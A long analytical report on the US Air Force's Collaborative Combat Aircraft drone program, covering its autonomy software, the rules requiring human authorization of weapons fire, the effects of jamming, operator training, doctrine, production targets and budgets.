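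### Whether general-purpose AI will close the gap

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have improved much faster than air combat software has in public tests. They probably matter most to CCAs as tools for the engineers. ACE changed 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, which is the kind of work that models now do well. Models can also build test scenarios, look for faults in a simulator and search flight data for the cause of a failure. Writing combat software will therefore probably take less time in 2028 than it did in 2022.

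It is less clear that such a model should fly the aircraft. A flight controller has to respond predictably many times a second, on a computer that fits in a small jet. By that standard, large models are slow and need a lot of computing power. They are better suited to the top of a layered system, where they could interpret a pilot's orders or revise a plan every few seconds while smaller programs maneuver the aircraft. They could also explain the software's choices in the "pilot language" that the EOU's commander has asked for.

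General-purpose models have learned mostly from public text, code and images, while the details of enemy radars, missiles and tactics are largely secret, so a model can reason well about a fight and still be wrong for lack of facts. Nor can a model replace the flights that reveal where a simulator is wrong. The X-62A needed only months of preparation for its 2026 intercepts, but it still had to fly eight times against a real T-38. A test with several CCAs, crewed opponents and jamming will need far more aircraft, people and range time. Better AI will therefore shorten the work between flights much more than it reduces the number of flights.

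## Judging who authorizes the use of weapons

The Air Force requires a person to decide when a CCA fires, however good the software becomes. That rule separates the aircraft it is buying from a force that could fight without human direction. But a government can change a rule much faster than it can build jets, so a forecaster needs to know how hard this one would be to change.

### Who did what in the July 2026 firing

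In the YFQ-44A's first missile shot, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered an attack, and the aircraft fired "as instructed", according to an Anduril statement that Trevithick quotes.

Lattice did not have to find the target. The target existed only as data, so no sensor on the jet could have detected it. The operator's order determined what to attack, and nothing in Anduril's account suggests that the software had to choose between several targets or tell an enemy from a friend.

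The software had more to do after the order. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said in a U.S. Air Force release that such tests show CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The release also says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". The two statements are consistent only if "employ" refers to the decision to fire. The release doesn't list the parameters, but they could plausibly include a block of airspace and a time limit.

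The test is therefore good evidence that an uncrewed jet can launch a missile on a distant operator's order. It is weak evidence of the kind of autonomy that worries people, because a human made the most important decision, which was to engage. Replacing that human with a program might take little new code if the order to engage is a standard message, as A-GRA's design suggests, and the Air Force hasn't built in a safeguard. But writing a program that sends the order only when it should is far harder.

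*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes General Wilsbach, the chief of staff, as saying that the missile "was tracking the target", but he declined to say more. An AIM-120 normally uses its own radar to find its target near the end of its flight. The target was digital and could not reflect radar signals, so the missile was probably following position data.

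Accounts also differ on whether the missile had a warhead, though a warhead would not change who authorized the shot. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the missile inert, while The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) judged from the missile's colored bands that it was live.

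Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the YFQ-42A's November firing was also at a digital target, and that it followed flights that checked whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The governing policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

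A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even choose the moment to fire, as long as a person picks which ones to attack. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a particular model. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator tells it to attack four particular fighters, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any fighter of that type it meets.

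The Air Force also calls CCAs semi-autonomous, but it is mostly describing how they fly. A jet could fly an entire mission without human help and still be a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. CCAs appear to fit that category as the Air Force now uses them. This is an inference from the directive's definitions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

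A weapon's category determines who must approve it. Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, that it accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have examined it.

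Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, but only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. If the Air Force added such a mode to the CCA for emergencies, the aircraft would lose the exemption even if the mode stayed switched off.

Another exemption lets the Pentagon skip the senior reviews for some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or deployed drones against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The Air Force might use this to let a CCA shoot down missiles coming at it or at a nearby F-22. It is less clear whether an enemy fighter with a pilot inside counts as materiel. The operator must also be able to stop the engagement, so the exemption wouldn't cover a CCA whose link had failed.

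The testing rules cover both categories. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behavior. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features, and a new operating mode may need separate tests. These checks could slow some of the rapid updates that software companies promise. The testers may also have less money, because the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

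The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it doesn't define "appropriate". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as saying that under the policy "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe past practice, but the directive has a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

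### The overdue revision

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also promised a classified annex. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the best public guide.

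The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for AI systems that respect the chain of command. A new directive could follow either instruction more closely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse the categories. If a small change in wording made "specific target group" include every hostile aircraft in a marked zone, a much wider delegation to CCAs would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

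Congress may make the rules harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. In the same draft, the senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so they were not trying to stop such weapons.

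### When the link fails

An enemy can jam the radio link between a CCA and the person directing it. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its operator's limits to stop or get further instructions. It has no separate rule for a lost link, but its definitions imply that what a CCA may do depends on when the link fails.

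| When the link fails | What the aircraft could do | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has chosen a target | Patrol or go home without firing | No use of force |
| After an operator has chosen a target | Fire at that target if it is still within the limits, or break off | Semi-autonomous |
| After the missile has left | Let the missile continue with its own radar | Semi-autonomous |
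| Before anyone has chosen a target, but with standing permission to attack a type of aircraft | Choose a target and fire | Autonomous |

The second case is the hardest to reconcile with the Air Force's own description of CCAs. The directive lets software decide when to fire at a target that a person has already chosen, so a CCA could apparently fire several minutes after losing contact with its operator. But the Air Force says the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". Taken literally, that rules out the shot, because the operator couldn't call it off if the target turned out to be friendly.

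A strict rule that a human must authorize each use of weapons lets the enemy stop a CCA from firing by jamming its link. Suppose jamming cut the link on 40 percent of the occasions when a CCA could have fired. A fleet of 150 would then take about as many shots as a fleet of 90 with perfect links, the equivalent of losing 60 aircraft without the enemy shooting at any. Commanders would soon ask for permission to let the aircraft continue without human approval, especially if the other side's drones already did.

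Whether CCAs should be allowed to fire without human authorization depends on how often the software would hit the wrong aircraft. Suppose a CCA acting alone would shoot down an enemy 30 percent of the time, and a commander considers shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft 20 times as bad as shooting down an enemy is good. Delegation is then worthwhile only if such mistakes happen less than 1.5 percent of the time (30 percent divided by 20). These figures are illustrative, and no public test gives the real error rate. Even mediocre software might meet that standard far out over an ocean, in a zone closed to friendly aircraft, but it might not in a crowded sky where damaged allied jets are returning without working radios.

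An air force can counter jamming without delegating more weapons decisions to the aircraft. A crewed fighter flying close to its CCAs can use a shorter link, which is generally harder to jam than one to a distant ground station. An operator can also choose a particular group of enemy aircraft as targets before the link fails. Both methods keep a person involved in the decision, but the first puts a pilot nearer to danger and the second works only against aircraft that somebody has already found.

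### The case for binding limits

Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an "inadequate response" to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. The ethical objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person. The legal objection is that the laws of war require judgments that software may be unable to make, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians. If the software misjudges, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame the others. Campaigners also fear that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could turn a small incident into a war before anyone could intervene.

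The legal objection is weaker for CCAs than for many other weapons, because in air combat, unlike on a city street, a fighter on a combat mission is plainly a military target and few civilians are nearby. The objection still applies to the risk of hitting airliners, and to the ground attack missions that CCAs may fly later. The ethical objection doesn't depend on where the fighting happens.

Some critics worry more about haste. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defense secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire or harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then withdraw access to their bases, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the software into causing such an incident. Losing that access would be a practical problem for CCAs, which Wilsbach told Breaking Defense will probably have to "hop" through bases to reach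 a distant war.

The Air Force replies that human oversight is a "foundational principle" of the program and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. The Pentagon adds that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The White House argues that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians.

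This answer is good for CCAs as they fly today. It is less convincing about the future, because the promise is a policy that the government can revise. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the last revision seemed designed to make autonomous weapons easier to field. The answer also doesn't settle how much the operator will actually decide. If the software finds the target, recommends the attack and picks the moment, a busy operator may do little more than agree.

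### Whether authority will slow the timetable

The rule on human authority is unlikely to delay a first CCA unit or a large fleet. Both can fight with people choosing the targets, and the program avoids the senior reviews because it falls in the semi-autonomous category. The rule could still make each aircraft less useful under heavy jamming, so a fleet with seemingly enough aircraft might have less effect on a war than its size suggests.

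In peacetime, the rule is a real barrier to a force that fights without continuous direction, but in a major war it would be a weak one. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any one of four officials. The waiver doesn't cover testing or the requirement for human judgment, but the Pentagon wrote those rules and could plausibly rewrite them in days or weeks if a president wanted it to. A law like the Senate committee's draft would be a stronger constraint, because an operator can't supervise an aircraft that jamming has cut off, but Congress could change the law in an emergency.

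If a war began in early 2027, the government could authorize CCAs to choose their own targets long before anyone knew whether they would choose well. Both CCA firings used digital targets, and no public test has shown a CCA using its own sensors to pick out an enemy among friendly and civilian aircraft. Commanders would probably start with narrow permissions, such as attacking anything that flies in a closed zone, because those require the least from the software.

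How soon wartime permission would make a difference therefore depends on what the Air Force builds and tests beforehand. Warning signs would be an exercise in which testers deliberately cut the link, a firing in which the software chose among several real targets, or a new directive that defined a target group more loosely.

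## Turning aircraft into units: operators, tactics and doctrine

A president could relax the rules on firing in days, but training a squadron would take longer. If 20 finished CCAs arrived at a base tomorrow, the base would need people who could launch and repair them and keep them supplied with fuel and missiles. Fighter pilots would have to learn which commands the software accepts. Crews of other aircraft would need rules for sharing airspace with the CCAs, and commanders would need some idea of what to use them for.

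Cantwell reports that Air Force officials made much the same point at a conference in early 2026, listing doctrine, organization, training, maintenance, modernization, facilities and policy among the things the program still needed. Air forces have usually done much of this work after an aircraft is mature. Jensen, the EOU's commander, said that working out how to use a new capability has traditionally taken 10 to 15 years. He wants to do it in as little as two or three.

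### The Experimental Operations Unit

The EOU is based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and belongs to Air Combat Command, which prepares most American fighter units for war. The Air Force raised it to the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025, shortly before the first CCA flew. Trevithick and Altman call it "squadron-sized", but squadrons vary too much in size for this to give much idea of the headcount. If Jensen's two to three years run from June 2025, the unit should have workable tactics between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

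Engineers and test pilots normally make an aircraft safe before ordinary airmen start working out how to fight with it. The EOU started before the engineers had finished. For its April 2026 exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, officials combined the testers' legal authority with Air Combat Command's so that operators could use a prototype.

The exercise ran from April 5 to 12, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. A YFQ-44A flew in from Anduril's test site in Southern California, and the EOU then flew it daily from a simulated forward base. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that the ground equipment consisted of one ruggedized laptop and two hard cases. In a company post summarized by Air Force Times, Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that a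 handful of maintainers with a couple of days' training prepared the aircraft between flights.

The Air Force expects China to fire missiles at its large bases, so it plans to spread aircraft and people over many small airfields, an approach it calls Agile Combat Employment. An aircraft that needs only a laptop and a few people can operate this way, unlike one that needs a hangar full of equipment and 100 specialists.

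The exercise is weaker evidence for this than Anduril's account suggests. Edwards is one of the best-equipped test bases in the world, and its test wing provided dedicated infrastructure, cleared radio frequencies and adjusted airfield operations, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). A photograph published with that account shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft beside the airmen. A few people can evidently turn around a healthy YFQ-44A for a week. The exercise didn't test whether they could do the harder job of replacing a damaged engine on a Pacific island with no company technician nearby.

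The EOU has since practiced farther from home with a different aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which was developed for Australia and isn't part of the CCA program. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes how an MQ-28 flew with a crewed F-15EX during a large Pacific exercise. The unit also tested a forward arming and refueling point, a temporary site where ground crews refuel and rearm aircraft close to the fighting. Some lessons, such as how to move crews and fuel, should carry over to CCAs, but those specific to one aircraft, such as how long it takes to service, won't.

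### Beale and the aircraft in crates

In 2025 the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a CCA readiness unit, which is supposed to keep aircraft ready to deploy at short notice. Some will fly regularly from Beale. The others can stay in crates until needed, and the Air Force might store some at secure bases overseas. Most operational training will take place in simulators, and Beale won't be the school for CCA operators, according to Tirpak (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*.

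A fighter squadron flies regularly in peacetime, largely because its pilots would otherwise lose their skills. Mission autonomy doesn't need this practice, so a CCA unit can fly less and employ fewer people, which makes it easier to build a force quickly. CCA units might also suit the part-time airmen of the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve, who could keep up much of their training in simulators.

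Ground crews, however, do lose skills they don't practice, and they need real aircraft to practice unpacking a jet, fueling it and loading live missiles at night. Rare failures also take longer to appear in a fleet that seldom flies. The Air Force will have to decide how much of the savings from flying less to give up in order to find these failures.

Jensen's team is also studying "autonomous fighter squadrons". It has to settle whether existing specialists can do the work or some jobs need new training courses. A new course takes time to design and fill, so if many jobs need one, the Air Force would want to know well before the aircraft arrive.

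### Directing a CCA from a cockpit

Engineers worked up to the first F-22 flight with a real CCA in small steps over about a year. On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, standing in for a CCA, over a test range in Nevada. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) calls it a first for the program. General Atomics paid for the demonstration, and Lockheed Martin and the radio maker L3Harris took part.

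The pilot tapped an order on the tablet, and a computing module added to the F-22 let the jet run this new software. A radio in the jet sent the order to a matching radio in the MQ-20, where the autonomy software carried it out. In February 2026, the Air Force and General Atomics tried the idea again at Edwards with the government's own autonomy software and an interface from another company, Autonodyne, according to The Aviationist.

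Crewed fighters first flew beside the two CCA types in the summer of 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, treats those flights as a step toward real teaming, and D'Urso confirms that the fighter pilots did not control the drones. Flying close together is still worth practicing because pilots have to trust the drone beside them to hold its position.

In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The demonstration involved one fighter and one drone, but a Taiwanese news report, 曾 (2026), *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, lists at least six organizations that helped stage it, including two test units, a software group, the EOU and the office that manages the F-22. The test shows that the control link works, but the number of organizations involved suggests that using it is still far from routine. In an operational squadron, a pilot would have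 to do the same thing on an ordinary day with no engineers standing by.

### The tablet and the pilot's workload

TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes two executives who doubt that tablets are the right way for pilots to control drones, even though their companies had spent years working on them. Michael Atwood of General Atomics tried a tablet in a jet and found that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone fight with it and keep track of a drone. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said that a tablet "may be the fastest way to begin experimentation" but might not be what pilots end up with.

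The problem is worst in the F-22, which has one seat and is the first fighter scheduled to direct CCAs. In a two-seat jet such as the F-15EX, the second crew member could manage the drones.

On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey wants controls as intuitive as a phone, which hides a complicated machine behind a simple screen. Cropsey was still describing this problem as unsolved after the October flight and, given his position, that is a good reason not to treat the flight as the end of the work.

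How many CCAs one pilot can direct is also unsettled. The Air Force's early planning assumed two per fighter, and others have proposed three to eight. A pilot can direct roughly (1 − *a*) × *T* / *s* CCAs, where *a* is the share of his attention that his own jet needs, *T* is the seconds between orders to each CCA, and *s* is the seconds he needs to give one order. If his own jet takes 60 percent of his attention and each CCA needs a six-second order once a minute, he can direct four. To direct eight, he would have to give each order in three seconds or give each CCA orders half as often.

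This understates the difficulty for the pilot, because the need for orders won't be evenly spaced in a fight. All the aircraft may need a decision in the same ten seconds, while an enemy is shooting at him.

Better mission autonomy would help the pilot more than a better screen. If four CCAs can coordinate among themselves, the pilot can give one order to the group, and the four need little more attention than one. The formation flight that Stassis reported in November is a step in that direction. The number of CCAs per pilot therefore depends partly on the software, so a forecaster can use that number to measure progress in autonomy. If ordinary squadrons go from two to six per pilot, the software has probably taken over many of the pilot's decisions.

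### Trust, and software that keeps changing

Pilots will delegate tasks to a CCA only if they trust it. In a large strike, dozens of crews who have no control over the CCA must also trust it to stay in its assigned block of air. Officials say this trust comes from repetition, or "sets and reps". *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall also stressed simulations and exercises.

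Simulators let crews repeat exercises cheaply and safely, and Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes there. But the trust a pilot builds in a simulator is justified only if the real aircraft behaves the same way.

The program's own plans make this harder. Jensen hopes that operators will be able to fly, criticize the software, and return the next day to an improved version. If an update changes how a CCA turns or how closely it follows, some of the pilot's experience becomes misleading. The choice of a primary software supplier, planned for summer 2027, could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because crews who learned one company's software might have to learn how another's behaves. The Air Force can reduce the problem by keeping basic behavior stable and telling pilots exactly what has changed, but pilots probably can't become deeply familiar with software that changes every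 day.

### Emerald Flag

The first large test of this work is Emerald Flag, an exercise that a test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led since 2020. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, said the unit had not yet taken CCAs into a large exercise "for real". He expected older fighters, newer and stealthier ones, and CCAs to fly together on an offensive counterair mission, which means attacking an enemy's air power instead of waiting for it to attack. The exercise would also be the first live run of the full sequence of steps in a CCA mission.

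Bartlett said the Emerald Flag test would be small. He wanted to check that the radio and the target-selection button work, and to build some trust in the aircraft. These modest aims are sensible for two aircraft of each type, and they suit Emerald Flag, which usually concentrates on networks and command systems. If the test goes well, it will be good evidence that CCAs can fit into a larger operation, but only weak evidence that they would change its result.

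The trip to Florida was itself useful. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft can fly, so the Air Force would have needed special clearances, and Trevithick and Altman think crewed planes surely escorted the CCAs. A wartime commander could close the airspace and ignore most of these requirements, but in peacetime a squadron that needs an escort and several clearances for each long flight will train less.

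Neither type can refuel in the air. The route from Nevada is about 1,785 miles, and the reports imply that the aircraft flew it without stopping. If so, they can fly at least that far one way. With that range, an aircraft that has to return could go only about 900 miles out, and less if it saves fuel for fighting. Guam is roughly 1,700 miles from Taiwan. Unless the CCAs can fly much farther than this flight showed, they would need bases closer to the fighting, which is why the experiments with small crews and temporary airfields matter so much.

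### What CCAs are for

The Air Force knows it wants the first CCAs mainly to carry missiles and sensors for crewed fighters. There is much less agreement on whether the next generation should be capable aircraft that survive and come home or cheap ones that the Air Force can afford to lose.

In September 2025 Meink, the Air Force secretary, said he would like Increment 2 aircraft to cost perhaps $15 million each, about half as much as those in Increment 1. Industry officials told Tirpak that this price would buy something closer to a reusable cruise missile than a stealthy wingman. It could still act as a decoy, draw enemy missiles or scout ahead, but it would be less likely to survive a second or third mission.

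Lockheed Martin has taken the opposite approach with Vectis, a stealthy design due to fly in 2027. One industry official argued that some stealth will be essential as air defenses improve, and that CCAs without it would be "expensive cannon fodder". Alexander of General Atomics suggested also using CCAs to protect tankers and airborne command posts, which would free crewed fighters for other missions.

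Much of the argument depends on loss rates. If an aircraft has a chance *q* of being shot down on each mission, it lasts 1/*q* missions on average, and the average cost per mission is the aircraft's price times *q*. A $30 million aircraft with a 5 percent loss rate costs $1.5 million per mission. A $15 million aircraft costs the same if its loss rate is 10 percent. So the half-price aircraft is the better buy if it does the same work and the enemy shoots it down less than twice as often. But a cheap aircraft with a weak radar may do less on each mission, and an air force that loses aircraft twice as fast will run out sooner unless its factories can keep up.

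War games have tended to support fielding CCAs in large numbers. In a 2023 game about a war with China, run by the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, teams of experts generally favored larger numbers of cheaper aircraft. They sent CCAs ahead of crewed aircraft to serve as decoys, jammers and sensors and to fire missiles. A game like this can show how experienced officers would use CCAs, but the players have to assume that the aircraft and software work. The Air Force's Warfare Center has been gaming different mixes of aircraft and plans to check its ideas in tests and exercises, which should be more informative.

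In the fall of 2025, officials expected to need about another year to decide what Increment 2 should do. In December 2026, Trevithick still wrote that it "could include entirely new designs". Companies are spending money anyway. Northrop Grumman flew its Talon Blue in the fall of 2026, hoping for a share of later purchases (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

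The uncertainty shouldn't delay a first unit, which will fly Increment 1 aircraft, but it could matter a good deal for a large fleet. A squadron needs mechanics, spare parts and runways for landing if it expects its aircraft back, or a large stock of aircraft and a factory if it expects to lose most of them. The Air Force can't finish designing its later squadrons until it knows which kind of aircraft it is buying.

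### What doctrine says so far

Doctrine is an armed force's written guidance on how it normally fights. Tactics are more detailed, covering, for example, where a pilot should put two CCAs when four enemy fighters approach. The EOU is already working on tactics, but in early 2026 officials still listed doctrine as work to be done.

Some existing doctrine applies to CCAs. The Air Force's basic doctrine, rewritten in 2021, calls for centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. A senior commander sets the priorities, and leaders closer to the fighting decide how to carry them out, especially if they lose contact with headquarters. This suits a fighter pilot with two CCAs quite well, but it works less well if the pilot is shot down. A human wingman would then be expected to use his initiative, but the rules on weapons don't give a CCA the same freedom.

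CCA doctrine will have to specify who takes over in that case, and how quickly. It also needs to cover transfers of control between services, since the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange drones in flight. For example, it must establish which service's commander can recall an Air Force CCA that a Navy pilot is directing. Someone also has to decide how many CCAs a commander may sacrifice to save one crewed jet, which depends on what CCAs are for, and that is still disputed.

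Outsiders may not see the answers when they come, because detailed tactics are usually secret. A regular training course for CCA operators would be a better public sign, since the Air Force would have to agree on what to teach before starting one.

### What can be done early and what has to wait

Much of this work needs only a few prototypes, and the Air Force is sensibly doing it now. The table separates this work from the work that needs whole units.

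| Task | Possible with simulators and a few aircraft | Needs aircraft in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learning the controls and basic orders | Live practice with several CCAs per pilot, some of them failing |
| Tactics | Drills for two or four aircraft | Large attacks in which many aircraft are lost |
| Maintenance | Routine servicing, tools and manuals | Failure rates, spare parts and crews for weeks of flying |
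| Bases | Launching from one small site | Supplying many sites at the same time |
| Airspace | Separation rules and escorted flights | Routine flights among other traffic |
| Doctrine | Draft principles and lines of authority | Corrections after whole units have tried them |

Maintenance is the clearest case of work that has to wait until many aircraft are flying. Suppose a part fails on average once every 500 flight hours. If the prototypes fly 200 hours in total, there is about a two in three chance that the part never fails, and nobody knows to order spares. Twenty aircraft flying 25 hours a month each would reveal the problem in about a month. If most of those aircraft are stored in crates, it could take most of a year.

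The early work should therefore shorten the time between delivery and a usable squadron, but not eliminate it. A first unit will probably need at least several months with its own aircraft, even if the jets and software arrive on time. A large fleet will take longer, because hundreds of fighter pilots will have to learn what a small group at Nellis now knows.

In an emergency, the Air Force could skip some of this and send the EOU to war with whatever aircraft it had. The unit's airmen have more experience with CCAs than almost anyone else in uniform, and they are also the natural instructors for the next squadrons. Sending them would give a commander a few usable aircraft at once but delay the larger force.

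## Estimating how many aircraft can be built, and by when

Between April 2024 and September 2026, the Air Force's near-term target for CCAs rose from more than 100 aircraft to at least 500. The increase is larger than it looks, because the earlier target included aircraft still on order, while the later one counts only aircraft in service.

| Target | Who gave it | What it counts | Which CCAs |
|---|---|---|---|
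| More than 100 by 2029 | Kendall, April 2024 | Ordered or delivered | Increment 1 |
| More than 150 by the end of the decade | The Air Force, April 2026; Meink, June 2026 | Procured, which normally means ordered | Apparently Increment 1 |
| At least 500 by 2032 | Meink, September 2026 | In service | Reported as Increment 1 |
| About 1,000 eventually | Kendall, March 2023; the Air Force later | A planning assumption | All increments |

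Kendall gave Congress the first target just after the Air Force narrowed the competition to two builders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* quotes him as expecting "over 100 on order or delivered" in Increment 1. He also thought the Air Force might eventually buy as many as 2,000 aircraft.

Sources give different deadlines for the 150 aircraft. The Air Force told Congress in April 2026 that it would buy them before fiscal 2031, which begins on October 1, 2030, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that in June, Meink promised them before the end of the decade. Forecast International, a defense market research firm, expects the two companies to build them through 2029 (*U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones*,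 2026). The latest deadline these sources allow is the end of 2030.

Meink announced the newest target in a speech on September 14, 2026, saying the Air Force intends to have "at least 500 of these in service by 2032". DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) takes "these" to mean the first CCAs, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, while Stassis's *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) describes them more loosely as autonomous aircraft. If later types count, other companies' factories could help meet the target. But as of March the Air Force had no production plan for Increment 2, so most of the 500 would probably have to be FQ-42s and FQ-44s.

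Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* reports another goal from the same speech, 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032. That total matches 500 CCAs plus 500 of a separate, cheaper drone that will succeed the MQ-9 Reaper, so it is different from Kendall's 1,000 CCAs.

### The money for 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, the Air Force requested $111 million for the program in its regular budget and $678 million from reconciliation, a special budget bill that can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, according to Defense One (2025). Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase* reports that it received $828 million, slightly more than it requested, with $151 million in regular funds and $677 million from reconciliation. More than four-fifths of the program's money that year therefore came from a one-time source.

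The 2027 request is the first to include money for buying aircraft. It consists of $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million for advance procurement (parts the Air Force must order early for the 2028 aircraft), and $1.37 billion for research and development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. All of the $996.5 million is in the regular budget (DefenseScoop, *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027*, 2026), so it doesn't depend on another special bill.

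Published totals for 2027 range from $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* gives the highest figure, and Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) gives the lower of the two middle figures. Adding up the parts separately removes most of the disagreement.

| Total for fiscal 2027 | Source | What it appears to include |
|---|---|---|
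| $1.43 billion | Army Recognition | Development, plus about $60 million |
| $2.37 billion | Military Times | Development and procurement |
| More than $2.5 billion | Forecast International | Development, procurement and advance procurement |
| $2.7 billion | U.S. Air Force | All of the above, plus almost $200 million |

Army Recognition's figure for 2026, $891 million, is also about $60 million higher than other counts, so it probably includes the same small budget line in both years. The Air Force's own total is harder to explain. The service describes it as a $1.7 billion increase, which implies about $1 billion in 2026, more than anyone else reports. The total may include related work, such as ground-control equipment. The procurement figures matter most for estimating the size of the fleet, and the sources agree on those.

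Congress had not finished with the request by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in June, cutting some Air Force programs and adding to others (Stassis, *House committee advances spending bill with cuts to Air Force flying hours*, 2026). By August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had marked it up (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

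This matters more for CCA than for an established program, because the first production lot can't start on stopgap funding. In fiscal 2025 the military ran on stopgap funding for the whole year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A repeat could delay the first lot by most of a year, even if both factories were ready.

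Allies won't fill the gap soon. In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first ally to contribute, paying for two aircraft that will remain American property.

### How many aircraft the money buys

The Air Force has not said how many CCAs it would buy in 2027. The price is also secret, so any count has to start from the Air Force's goal of less than about $30 million per aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported price estimates as low as $5 million, probably for much simpler aircraft.

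At $30 million each, $996.5 million would buy 33 aircraft, and at $25 million, almost 40. Some of the money will go to spare parts, though. If spares took a tenth of it, the Air Force could afford 30 aircraft at the higher price, the number analysts gave Military Times.

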